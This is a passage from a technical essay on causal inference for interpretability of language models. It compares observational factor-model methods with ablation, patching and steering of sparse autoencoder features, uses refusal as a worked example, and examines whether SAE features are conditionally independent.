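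Kong, Yang and Wang (2019), in *Identifiability of causal effects with multiple causes and a binary outcome*, instead assume a form for a yes-or-no outcome, in which a known curve converts a weighted sum of the treatments and a single confounder into the probability of a yes. They also assume that the treatments are normally distributed and that the confounder affects at least three of them, with a known direction of influence for at least one. They prove that the effects are then identified unless the curve is the cumulative normal distribution or a sharp threshold. Their estimates were better than those from plain regression in simulations and were robust to some error in the assumed curve.

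Refusal would fit the theorem only if the recorded features and the concept completely determined its log-odds. When a model samples its reply at the usual setting, the probability of refusal is by definition a logistic function of the log-odds, and the theorem allows a logistic curve. But any other influence on refusal changes the curve in a way the researcher doesn't know. A rescaled normal curve also stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere, so the method depends on very small differences in shape, which is the kind of reliance on a model's form that D'Amour warns against.

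The restriction to one confounder is an even bigger obstacle. Kong and colleagues note that when there are several confounders, infinitely many sets of effects generally fit the data.

### Reporting a range

A researcher who finds none of these assumptions convincing can report the full range of effects consistent with the factor model. Zheng and colleagues use their bound on the bias to compute this range in a sensitivity analysis. The plain regression estimate lies at the middle of the range, so it has the smallest worst-case error.

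In the first row of the four-feature table, the unexplained variance is 1.2, and the bias in each coefficient must lie between −0.49 and 0.49. The effect of the first feature is then between 0.71 and 1.69, so it must be a cause. The effects of the other three are each between −0.29 and 0.69, so each could be a cause or a bystander. Without any assumption about a majority, the method can show that a feature has an effect, but it can't show that a feature has no effect.

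The range also reveals the rule's failure in the table's last row. The rule's answer of 0, 0, 0 and −1 could be right only if g were 6, but then the concept alone would contribute 7.2 to an unexplained variance that totals only 1.2. The check works there because the effects are large. If the three active features had effects of 0.2 instead of 1, the wrong answer would require a g of only 2, which the unexplained variance allows.

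Zheng and colleagues also calculate how strong the confounding must be to overturn a conclusion. In the example, the concept would have to explain a sixth of the unexplained variance to account for a coefficient of 0.2, and could not account for a coefficient of 1.2 even if it explained all of that variance. A researcher can compare the required share with the share explained by known variables, such as a harmfulness rating, to judge whether confounding of that strength is plausible.

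They also suggest using beliefs about the effects as a group to choose a model from the range, for example by minimising the sum of the squared effects. In the first row of the table, this would give 0.75 for the first feature and −0.25 for each of the others, so it would not identify the bystanders. Maximising the number of zero effects, as Shi and colleagues do, would give the right answer, but only because most of the features are inactive.

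Of these methods, sensitivity analysis requires the least knowledge about how a model produces refusals. The researcher can measure the unexplained variance of the log-odds directly, and can reduce it by recording more of the features that affect refusal. The method still relies on a correct factor model, and its practical version assumes that the outcome rises or falls steadily with each hidden concept. That assumption is reasonable for harmfulness, but less so for a concept such as prompt length, because very short and very long prompts might both make refusal more likely.

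## The case for intervening on the model instead

A researcher with a copy of a language model can set a feature to any value, run the remaining layers and measure the outcome. Epidemiologists studying smoking can't assign people to smoke, so they rely on assumptions they can't test.

The edit happens partway through a run, after the model has read the prompt. The edited and unedited runs have the same prompt and therefore the same harmfulness, so U can't explain a difference between them. The second run also shows a potential outcome that can't be observed from the first.

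### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a feature. In the refusal example, the researcher runs the model on a harmful prompt up to the chosen layer, computes A1, and subtracts the feature's contribution, A1·d1, from the activation, leaving the other features and the SAE's error e unchanged. The later layers then process the edited activation, and the researcher compares the new log-odds of refusal with the original.

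This version, zero ablation, sets the feature to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of prompts. The table shows both ablations applied to a harmful prompt from the invented data. Both features are on for this prompt.

| Edit | Log-odds of refusal | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 95% |
| A1 set to 0 | −2 | 12% |
| A1 set to its average, 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| A2 set to 0 or 0.5 | 3 | 95% |

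Zero ablation gives the true effects, 5 for A1 and 0 for the weapon feature, without a factor model. One prompt is enough only because the invented effects are the same on every prompt. In a real model, the researcher would average over many prompts. Mean ablation needs some care because it lowers the log-odds where A1 was on and raises them where it was off, so the changes average to zero over all 1,000 prompts.

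Activation patching replaces a value in one run with the value from another. The researcher saves A1 from a run on a harmful request, then substitutes it for A1 in a run on a recipe request. If A1 was on for the harmful request and off for the recipe, the log-odds rise from −4 to 1. Patching A2 doesn't change the log-odds. Researchers often patch the whole activation at a layer, which transfers every feature and e together. The measured effect may then include some of the 2 points that harmfulness adds by unrecorded routes, so whole-layer patching can locate information relevant to refusal without showing which feature carries it.

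Steering adds a multiple of a direction, α·d1, to the activation, often at every token and often with a large α. It estimates how the model responds to a change of that size. In the linear model the response is always 5α, but a real model's response can level off or reverse.

An experiment on a probe has to specify the direction of the edit as well as the score, because many different changes to an activation raise the probe's score by one unit, and these changes can affect refusal differently.

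### What an intervention can establish

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Associational claims describe correlations. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there. Interventional claims describe the average effect of an edit. If editing the layer changes the refusal rate, the researcher can say so for the prompts tested, but can't yet call the layer *the* refusal mechanism or expect the result to hold for new jailbreaks. Counterfactual claims concern single cases, such as which edit would have made the model refuse a particular jailbreak that it answered.

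Successful patching shows that a component is sufficient to shift the output, but not that it is necessary, since other components may be able to do the same. Successful steering shows that a direction can be used to control the model, though the direction may mix several concepts. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

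On the causal ladder, evidence from one level does not by itself justify claims at the next. The deconfounder estimates causal effects from associations, so it needs additional assumptions. This is a legitimate approach, and much of causal inference studies which assumptions suffice, but intervening on the model measures the effects instead of relying on those assumptions.

Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a fully specified edit to one prompt. The log-odds are a fixed function of the prompt and the edit, so we can check the claim by rerunning the model with the edit. A claim like "the model refused because of A1" is harder to verify, because it depends on what else the researcher holds fixed and on whether another feature would have caused the refusal without A1.

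### Testing features that correlate with a behaviour

In 2024, *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* gave an early, clear example of a feature that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. A two-layer model had learned to write arithmetic expressions, and one SAE feature was active exactly when the model needed one more expression to finish. In the reported examples, clamping the feature to zero, or to its maximum in either direction, did not change how many expressions the model wrote. Recent tests on ordinary language models have more often found that such interventions have effects, though many are small.

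The largest of these tests concerns features that fire on a single word and its variants. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated such features wherever they fired in 4,096 passages. They compared the resulting change in the model's raw score for the word with the change from ablating other features of similar strength. Ablating the single-word features did significantly more damage in 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE.

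A significant result for a layer is weak evidence about any one feature in it. Ablation lowered the score by an average of 0.52 for numbers but only 0.06 for ordinary nouns, and just 13 percent of the noun features changed it by more than 0.1. With the LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank among the model's predictions stayed within about twice its original value for 96 to 98 percent of features, compared with 62 to 71 percent for most of the Gemma SAEs. Those SAEs were trained on different language models, but Cho and colleagues also compared features for the same words in two SAE families trained on the same Gemma models, and the features differed in how much their removal disturbed later layers. So whether a word's feature is a cause can depend on which SAE it came from.

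*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure: state the hypotheses, extract features, intervene on them, test them on reworded prompts, and evaluate them as monitors. Munigety tried it on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The features came from an SAE and fired strongly when a particular name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one.

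Ablating one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, from a baseline of about 3.7, and barely changed it on prompts with other names. The model still answered 98 percent of prompts correctly with 15 features ablated at once. Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary for it. The test with 15 features is weaker than it sounds, because the top ten features belong to ten different names, so most of the ablated features were irrelevant to any given prompt.

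Among those ten, the features that distinguished right from wrong most sharply tended to have the smallest effects (r = −0.56). Ten features are too few to establish a negative relationship, since a correlation this strong would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. But the result doesn't support the common practice of ranking features by selectivity, which would also have missed the causal feature in Kazei's refusal data.

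Rewording the prompts left the features firing reliably but cut the average effect of ablating one from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A feature's b is therefore an average over a particular set of prompts, however the researcher estimates it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats the comparability of a feature's downstream effects across contexts as a property worth measuring in its own right.

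In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) intervened on the text instead of the features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the top 100 features that fire more on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text. Then they inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the features in each combination responded. This means that many apparent reasoning features were at least partly detectors of words such as "wait".

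For 248 of the features that didn't respond, another language model wrote ordinary text designed to activate the feature and paraphrased real reasoning to keep it from activating. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The standard was strict, since the other model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

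These experiments show what activates a feature but not what the feature then does, and even a detector of the word "wait" might affect the model's answers. A small steering test examined this for three features of Gemma-3-12B by adding twice each feature's maximum activation. Ma and colleagues describe the outcome as minimal changes or degradations, and some of the degradations were large. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 to 13.6 percent with one feature and to 20.2 percent with another. Those two features can affect the output when steered that strongly, but the test doesn't show whether they contribute to reasoning at their usual strength.

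### Ranking features and removing a cue

Testing every feature separately is slow, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, rank them by an estimate. The quantity they want is the effect of changing a feature from a, its value on one prompt, to a′, its value on a contrasting prompt:

effect = Y(first prompt, feature set to a′) − Y(first prompt)

When there is no contrasting prompt, they use zero for a′. The simplest approximation is

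effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (slope of Y with respect to the feature, at a)

A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model. A backward pass works back from the output to calculate the slope for every feature at once. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass therefore give an estimate for every feature in the model.

Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most SAE features but too low in the earliest layers. They fixed this by averaging the slope at ten points between a and a′, a method called integrated gradients that takes more compute. They then averaged each feature's estimated effect over the prompts and kept the features whose average was above a threshold. They did the same with the SAE errors, so the resulting "circuit" can include parts of the computation that the features don't capture.

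The researchers used such a circuit to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier. The training data were biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a classifier meant to predict profession could learn to predict gender instead. In a classifier built on the small model Pythia-70M, the circuit had 67 features. A person read examples of what each feature responded to and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and the researchers zero-ablated those. The table gives accuracies in percent on a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses. A gender accuracy of 50 means the classifier does not use gender.

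| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
| 55 chosen features ablated | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Chosen features ablated, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With Gemma-2-2B, ablation raised accuracy on profession only from 67.7 to 76.0 percent, but retraining afterward on the original biased data raised it to 95.0 percent.

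This is strong evidence for intervening. Gender predicted profession in every training biography, so the deconfounder would have had very little to compare in records of ordinary runs on that set. The ranking wasn't enough on its own, however, because the gender features did cause the classifier's decisions, and a person had to judge that they shouldn't.

### Edits outside the normal range

An edited activation may be one that no prompt would produce. Suppose two coordinates of an activation always lie within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first coordinate of the first activation into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the origin. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this and shows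 that three common techniques, including SAE reconstruction, shift activations away from their natural distribution.

The shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a pathway the model never uses on real prompts, because the edit can then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism. A feature might look like a cause of refusal only because the researcher set it to a value it never takes on real prompts.

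To see whether researchers could detect this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on any of the test prompts but could become active after an edit. Liu and Chen then switched them off to find out which successful edits had depended on them. Across 1.4 million interventions, these edits were hard to detect with the obvious check, which measures how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures did worse than guessing, because edits that succeeded through the hidden pathways tended to produce activations closer to natural ones.

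A better check limits the neurons in later layers to the ranges they show in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the decision disappears. This worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. More worryingly, about 30 percent of one method's successes on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B relied on such neurons. That method trains a direction to produce the desired answer, and Liu and Chen had barred it from using the genuine direction. Ablating a single SAE feature doesn't involve searching for a direction, and it usually moves the feature to a value it often takes anyway, so it is probably much less prone to this problem than a trained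 direction or strong steering.

Some studies do keep edited activations close to natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), steering, patching and noising all kept Gemma 3's activations at almost their original length, with a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99. This is evidence against gross disruption, but given Liu and Chen's results, it doesn't prove that an edit worked through the model's usual mechanism.

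### Compensation by later components

When researchers ablate a component, later ones often appear to make up for the loss, which is called self-repair. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied self-repair in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the signal behind the verdict. They weakened that signal in steps and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the verdict at each one.

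Of the 81 directions examined that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a contribution that changed in roughly a straight line with the strength of the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at others fairly well. Of the 68, 52 were "counterweights", which push against the signal, and 16 reinforced it. The counterweights were already opposing the signal in the unedited model. On this account, an ablation leaves the counterweights with less to oppose and doesn't switch anything on. The evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, so other kinds of self-repair may work differently.

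Ablation still gives the right estimate when a later component offsets part of a feature's effect. Suppose A1 would add 8 to the log-odds of refusal by itself, but a later component subtracts 3 whenever A1 is on. Ablation then gives an effect of 5, which equals A1's b because b includes effects through later layers. The 5 shouldn't be read as the effect A1 would have by itself.

True backups are a bigger problem for sorting features. If either of two features is enough to cause a refusal, ablating either one alone on a prompt where both are on changes nothing, and the researcher may dismiss both. Ablating them together reveals the effect. An SAE with 32,768 features has about 537 million pairs, but if only 50 features are active on a token, there are just 1,225 pairs to test there. Searching for larger groups of backups quickly becomes impractical.

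### Side effects on other features

Overlap between SAE directions also makes edits less precise. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, adding one unit of the first adds 0.3 units along the second. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves a bound on the unintended change in a simplified model's output. The part of the bound that comes from the edit grows with the square of the edit's size and with the sum of the squared cosines between the edited direction and all the others.

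That sum can't be small in a large dictionary. For 32,768 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions, a standard geometric limit that Miller and colleagues cite implies an average of at least 15, and random directions would give about 16. Most of this comes from thousands of tiny overlaps, which may well have little effect on later layers. The avoidable part comes from pairs of directions much more closely aligned than they would be by chance.

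Miller and colleagues penalised such overlaps in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and then fine-tuned the language model around it. When they replaced features that represent first names, they found that stronger penalties made the edits more isolated without reducing accuracy on school mathematics problems. In one example, replacing the "Mike" feature turned Mike into Aquaman, and the model still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year. This method is useful for building a model that is easy to edit, but not for learning how an existing model works, because the fine-tuning changes the model.

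*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering improved safety behaviour but damaged unrelated capabilities. It tries to forecast such damage from properties of the SAE before anyone edits the model.

### The choice of baseline

Ablation must replace the value it removes with another, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model's components. A component's output consists of an average level plus variation around it. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Resample ablation instead uses the component's value on a different prompt.

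The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more in some models than in others. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the performance drops caused by each. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in five model families, whose average activations are close to zero. It was 0.77 in Gemma and 0.54 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero.

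The choice of replacement matters much more for claims that a small set of features is enough to produce a behaviour than for claims that removing the set does damage. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested zeros, averages and resampled values on the same set of components. When the experiment removed those components, the choice of replacement changed the result by seven percentage points. When it kept them and replaced everything else, the model's prediction stayed the same in 33 percent of cases with zeros, 5 percent with averages and 3 percent with resampled values.

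Ahmad and colleagues put all the baselines on one scale. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on a true statement and 6 on a matching false one. Setting it to 8, the midpoint, removes the difference between the two, and setting it to 6 replaces the true statement's value with the false one's. Setting it to 0 overshoots the midpoint by 8, four times the distance from the midpoint to either natural value. The overshoot varies from pair to pair, so a researcher who uses zero ablation intervenes with a different strength on each prompt without choosing that strength.

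Zero is a better baseline for SAE features than for neurons, because SAE features are zero on most tokens. If A1 is 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a matching harmless one, zero ablation and patching from the harmless prompt are the same edit. Probe scores have no natural zero, so a researcher who edits along a probe direction should report results for several baselines.

### Where observational methods might still help

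The first argument for the deconfounder is that ablating features can take too much compute. Ablating each of 32,768 features on 1,000 prompts would take about 33 million runs, but removing a feature that is already at zero changes nothing, so only active features need testing. With 50 active features per token, that takes 50,000 runs for one layer and one token position. This is feasible for a small model, but may not be for a large model, many layers or a million prompts.

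Gradient estimates remove most of the remaining need for a low-compute way to screen features. One forward and one backward pass per prompt are enough to estimate the effect of zero-ablating each active feature in every layer. The researcher can then directly ablate the few hundred features with the largest estimated effects. Fitting a factor model to the same features would also require a forward pass on every prompt, so the deconfounder would avoid only the backward passes, and it would rely on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

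The shortcut works when three conditions hold. First, the researcher must have the model's weights. Second, the outcome must change smoothly with the activations, as the log-odds of a refusal's first word do. If the outcome is another model's verdict on a long sampled reply, there is no simple slope to calculate. Third, the outcome must change roughly linearly between the activation's old and new values. For example, if a later layer adds 2 to the log-odds once A1 passes 0.5, the slope at A1 = 1 is zero, although ablating A1 would remove the full 2. Averaging the slope over several points helps with gradual curves, and direct ablation handles sharp steps.

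The case for observational methods is stronger with logged data. A company might keep feature values and outcomes from past conversations but delete the prompts for privacy, or it might have retired the model that produced the replies. Some outcomes also lie outside the model, such as whether a user rephrased the request or gave up after a refusal. Rerunning the model with a feature ablated shows how the reply would have changed, but not how that user would have reacted.

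The other case is a model that a researcher can read but not edit. An outside auditor, for example, might receive feature values through a restricted interface, with no access to the weights. This case is narrow, because an auditor who can also read gradients can estimate ablation effects without changing any activation.

In these cases, researchers can't check the deconfounder's answer by ablation on the same system. The best available reassurance would be a record of the two methods agreeing on models where researchers can run both.

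## Are features independent once the shared concept is known?

Conditional independence allows a weapon-vocabulary feature and a hostile-tone feature to be correlated across all prompts, but requires them to vary independently among harmful prompts. Features from real SAEs very probably violate this condition in several ways, and one common type of SAE violates it by construction.

### What SAE training assumes

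Training an SAE with a penalty on the sum of its features amounts to assuming in advance that the features are independent. If λ is the strength of the penalty, minimising the loss gives the most probable feature values under a prior belief about them, and the prior is proportional to

exp(−λ(A1 + … + Am)) = exp(−λA1) × … × exp(−λAm)

Variables are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses this reading of the loss to prove that SAEs assume independence between tokens. The same arithmetic shows that SAEs also assume independence between features.

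The assumption doesn't make the learned features independent. The penalty on A1 is the same whether or not A2 is on, so it does little to stop them from firing together, and leaving out a feature that helps reconstruct the activation raises the reconstruction error. The data can therefore easily override the prior. In Lubana and colleagues' measurements, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of the variance in an activation, even though the prior treats tokens as unrelated.

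The prior also describes the wrong kind of independence for the deconfounder, which requires features to be independent once the shared concept is known. Under the prior, features are independent across all prompts, so a factor model fitted to them would find no shared factors.

A mismatched prior may still distort the features. In vision models, the prior treats neighbouring image patches as independent. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that this helps to split single objects across several features. When they built the dependence between neighbours into training, the SAEs recovered known concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. The study concerns dependence between patches, so it is only indirect evidence about features at one token.

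### General and specific features

Explosives are a kind of weapon, so a feature for explosives should fire only when a feature for weapons does. Suppose the weapon feature fires on 40 percent of harmful prompts and the explosives feature on 10 percent, always together with the weapon feature. Independent features with these rates would fire together on 4 percent of harmful prompts, but these fire together on 10 percent, so they are still dependent once we know a prompt is harmful.

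No valid Z can remove the dependence between the weapon and explosives features. The weapon feature is off on some prompts, so there must be a value of Z at which it can be off. If the features are independent at that value, the explosives feature can never fire there, because it would sometimes fire without the weapon feature, which never happens. But Wang and Blei's definition of a separator requires every feature to keep some randomness once Z is fixed, so the explosives feature can't always be 0 at that value. The same argument applies to any two features that never fire together.

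Real families of features are less strict. *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that earlier work identified "parent" and "child" features by this firing pattern alone, and argues that the pattern is necessary but not sufficient, because a feature that fires very often will look like the parent of many unrelated features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data, can also make a child feature fire more strongly when its parent does, as when a feature for a dog breed fires more strongly because the dog feature does. The two strengths are then dependent even among tokens where both features are on.

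Sparsity also encourages the opposite pattern, called feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that have their own specific feature. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature for US cities that stays off for New York and Detroit. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, which sums the feature activations. If the general and specific directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, two separate features add 2 to the sum, while one feature pointing along their combination adds only 1.41.

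With complete absorption, the weapon feature would fire on 30 percent of harmful prompts and never alongside the explosives feature. If absorption affected exactly two thirds of the explosives prompts, the features would be independent, but only because the positive and negative dependence happened to cancel.

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" to mean a whole family of concepts collapsing into one shared direction, and calculates when this gives a lower loss than separate features. It models each specific concept as the shared direction plus its own direction of length α, and defines the loss as the squared error plus λ for each active feature. When k of the specific concepts are present, separate features leave no error, so their loss is λk. The shared direction alone leaves a squared error of α²k, so its loss is λ + α²k, which is lower when λ exceeds α²k/(k −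 1).

With α = 1 and λ = 1.5, separate features give a lower loss when two members of the family are present (3 against 3.5), but the shared direction gives a lower loss when four are present (5.5 against 6). If every token received the code with the lower loss, the specific features would all switch off together once enough members of the family were present. Each feature would then carry information about the others even when the shared concept is known.

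SAEs trained on artificial data closely matched the formula in 12 of 16 settings. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, the directions for families of related nouns also followed the predicted order. On families that Zhang and colleagues had set aside for the test, the rank correlations had the predicted sign at two layers, with magnitudes of 0.61 and 0.91. These results are good evidence about the directions an SAE learns, but they don't show how often the features fire together.

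### Split concepts and mixed features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) offer an explanation for feature splitting. A concept that is either present or absent needs only one feature, but some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as dozens of features each covered a different arc.

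Suppose a harm concept splits like this into four features, with exactly one firing on each harmful prompt and each firing on 25 percent of them. If the features were independent among harmful prompts, any two would fire together on about 6 percent of those prompts, but they never do. A factor model could explain this pattern by adding the position on the circle to Z. However, that position determines which feature fires, so the features would again not vary once Z is known.

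Michaud and colleagues don't know how common such tiling is in real SAEs, and it did not occur when their artificial concepts also varied in strength. Splitting by word sense is easier to find. *MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) describes a GPT-2 large feature for the word "too" that a modified SAE replaced with two features, one for "too hot" and one for "me too". A single use of the word rarely has both senses, so at any value of Z the two features should be active together less often than independence would predict.

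Splitting and absorption tend to get worse as an SAE gets wider, while an SAE with too few features can suffer from hedging, where a feature mixes in correlated concepts. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on artificial activations with two concepts, where the second was present only when the first was, and in a fifth of those cases. The feature's direction included the second concept at about a quarter of the weight of the first, because the blend reconstructs the activations better on average. The feature tracked only one concept when the two were independent, and included a negative amount of the second when they were negatively correlated.

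They then measured hedging in real SAEs by adding features and checking how far the existing directions shifted. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 features, hedging fell sharply as the SAEs got larger but never reached zero.

Hedging makes features dependent when several of them contain the same missing concept. If two features each include a quarter of a concept with variance 1, the concept gives them a covariance of about 0.06, which remains until Z includes it. A factor model can in principle find this shared cause, so hedging threatens the condition less than splitting does. But hedging makes the results harder to interpret, because a mixed feature's b doesn't describe the effect of any single concept.

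### Several concepts at once

Even clean features are dependent if Z omits a concept that they share. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence in which a muddy footprint and a broken window point to a burglary. Features for these two clues will rise together in burglary stories, and harmfulness explains little of this correlation. Z therefore needs a component for burglary and one for every other topic that links two recorded features.

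The number of components may also depend on the length of the prompt. Lubana and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, which is roughly the number of separate ways they vary, and found that it grew steadily with position in the text. A factor model that is adequate for short prompts may leave a lot of dependence between features in long ones.

### Probes that share an activation

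Probes have no sparsity penalty, but all the probes at a layer read the same activation. The score of a linear probe is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. If w1 and w2 are the lists of weights for two probes, their scores are uncorrelated at a fixed Z only if

w1ᵀ Σ w2 = 0

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations at that Z. This is a demanding requirement. When an activation has 2,048 entries, at most 2,048 scores that still vary can satisfy it for every pair. A researcher with 3,000 linear probes on one layer therefore can't meet the condition, however carefully they train the probes. SAE features can avoid this limit because they aren't linear functions of the activation.

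Overlapping labels make the problem worse. If most of the harmful prompts in a training set are also rude, a probe for either harm or rudeness can be accurate by partly detecting the other. Each probe's score then partly reflects the other concept, even on prompts where the two don't occur together.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested how such correlations affect probes and SAEs. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 training sentences with four labelled concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). A hidden common cause set the correlation between a chosen pair, such as positive sentiment and the science domain. The deconfounder assumes this structure, except that here the researchers controlled the cause. They trained SAEs and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and measured how well the best feature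 tracked each concept.

Probes tracked the concepts best, and their accuracy stayed fairly stable until the correlation reached about 0.5. Above that, most methods, including probes, got worse. Mueller and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for correlates of the concept they study, because its feature may also encode them.

Most SAE features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier kept improving substantially until it had at least ten of a concept's features. If a harm concept were spread out in the same way, a factor model would have several features to use, but some might be split features that depend on one another for reasons other than the shared concept.

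When the researchers steered single features, most also affected unrelated concepts. For one SAE type on Gemma, the average independence score was 0.21 at a training correlation of 0.1. At that score, the features for other concepts together move a concept about five times as much as its own feature does. Raising the correlation to 0.9 did not clearly lower the scores, so the interference doesn't seem to come mainly from correlated training data.

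Steering two features together had an effect almost exactly equal to the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every case. This is some evidence for the linear outcome equation, although the outcomes were probe readings of simple concepts, not behaviour such as refusal. The study didn't measure how pairs of features vary when the common cause is fixed, so it doesn't directly test the independence condition.

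### Measured co-occurrence

The phi coefficient measures how often two features fire together, compared with chance. If they fire at rates p1 and p2, and both fire at rate p12, then

φ = (p12 − p1p2) / √(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

φ is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. In the invented data with 1,000 prompts, φ for the two features is 0.36 over all prompts and 0 within each half, harmful and harmless.

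Levinson calculated φ for about 209 million pairs of SAE features in GPT-2 large, using 35 million tokens. The average absolute value of φ was 0.0023, which is small but about 16 times the 0.00014 that sampling noise would produce if the features were independent and the tokens unrelated.

The scale is also misleading for rare features. This SAE has 20,480 features and uses 64 per token on average, so a typical feature fires on 0.3 percent of tokens. Two such features that never fired together would have a φ of only −0.003. An average of 0.0023 is therefore possible even if many pairs never fire together.

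These figures cover all text, so part of the dependence may come from shared concepts that a good Z would capture, but they don't show how much would remain. Levinson found that dependence is hard to remove through training. A penalty on directions that a second, smaller SAE could easily reconstruct lowered the average φ by 7.5 percent, but the strongest version of the penalty raised it by about 3 percent.

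### SAEs with a fixed number of active features

A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest features on each token. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) describes this as replacing a soft prior with a hard constraint. A short calculation shows that the constraint makes exact conditional independence impossible.

Let Sj be 1 if feature j is on and 0 if it is off. Exactly k features are on for every prompt, so S1 + … + Sm always equals k and has a variance of zero, including at any fixed value of Z. If the features are independent at that value, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the variances:

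0 = p1(1 − p1) + … + pm(1 − pm)

Here pj is the probability that feature j is on at that Z. No term can be negative, so every term must be zero, and each pj is either 0 or 1. Z therefore determines which features are on. Active features can still vary in strength, but inactive features are always 0, which is the kind of point mass that Wang and Blei's definition forbids.

Such a Z would also be nearly as complicated as the features. An SAE that activates 50 of 32,768 features has about 10¹⁶¹ possible active sets.

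The practical effect may be small. If all m features have equal variance, a fixed total implies an average correlation of −1/(m − 1) between them, or about −0.00003 with 32,768 features. The correlation is stronger if only a few features are plausible at a given Z, and would average about −0.01 with 100 candidates for 50 places. The exact result also doesn't apply when a researcher analyses only part of the dictionary, because the number of active features in that part can vary. So the theory cannot apply exactly to the full dictionary, but families and split concepts probably cause much larger errors.

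Other SAE types avoid the constraint:

- SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the features can turn on any number of them.
- JumpReLU SAEs turn on each feature that passes its own threshold, so the number can vary.
- BatchTopK SAEs fix the total over a batch of tokens, and the number on any one token can vary. To measure co-occurrence, Levinson replaced the batch rule with a fixed threshold for each feature, so that a token's features did not depend on the rest of the batch.

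A TopK SAE also avoids the problem if it leaves some of the k places empty when fewer than k features have positive scores. SpADE, one of the SAE types in Mueller and colleagues' study, has a stricter version of the problem because its final step, sparsemax, makes the feature values sum to 1 on every token. Applying the same calculation to the values instead of the on/off variables shows that Z would have to determine every value exactly.

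### Causal links between layers

Features from different layers can also depend on each other because one causes the other. In Wang and Blei's example, A1 is normally distributed with variance 1, and A2 is A1 plus noise, which also has variance 1. A concept recorded at one layer and again at the next would behave much like this, because each layer adds to the activation it receives. Wang and Blei say that Z would have to equal A1 or A2 to make the two independent, which would leave that feature with no variation once Z is known.

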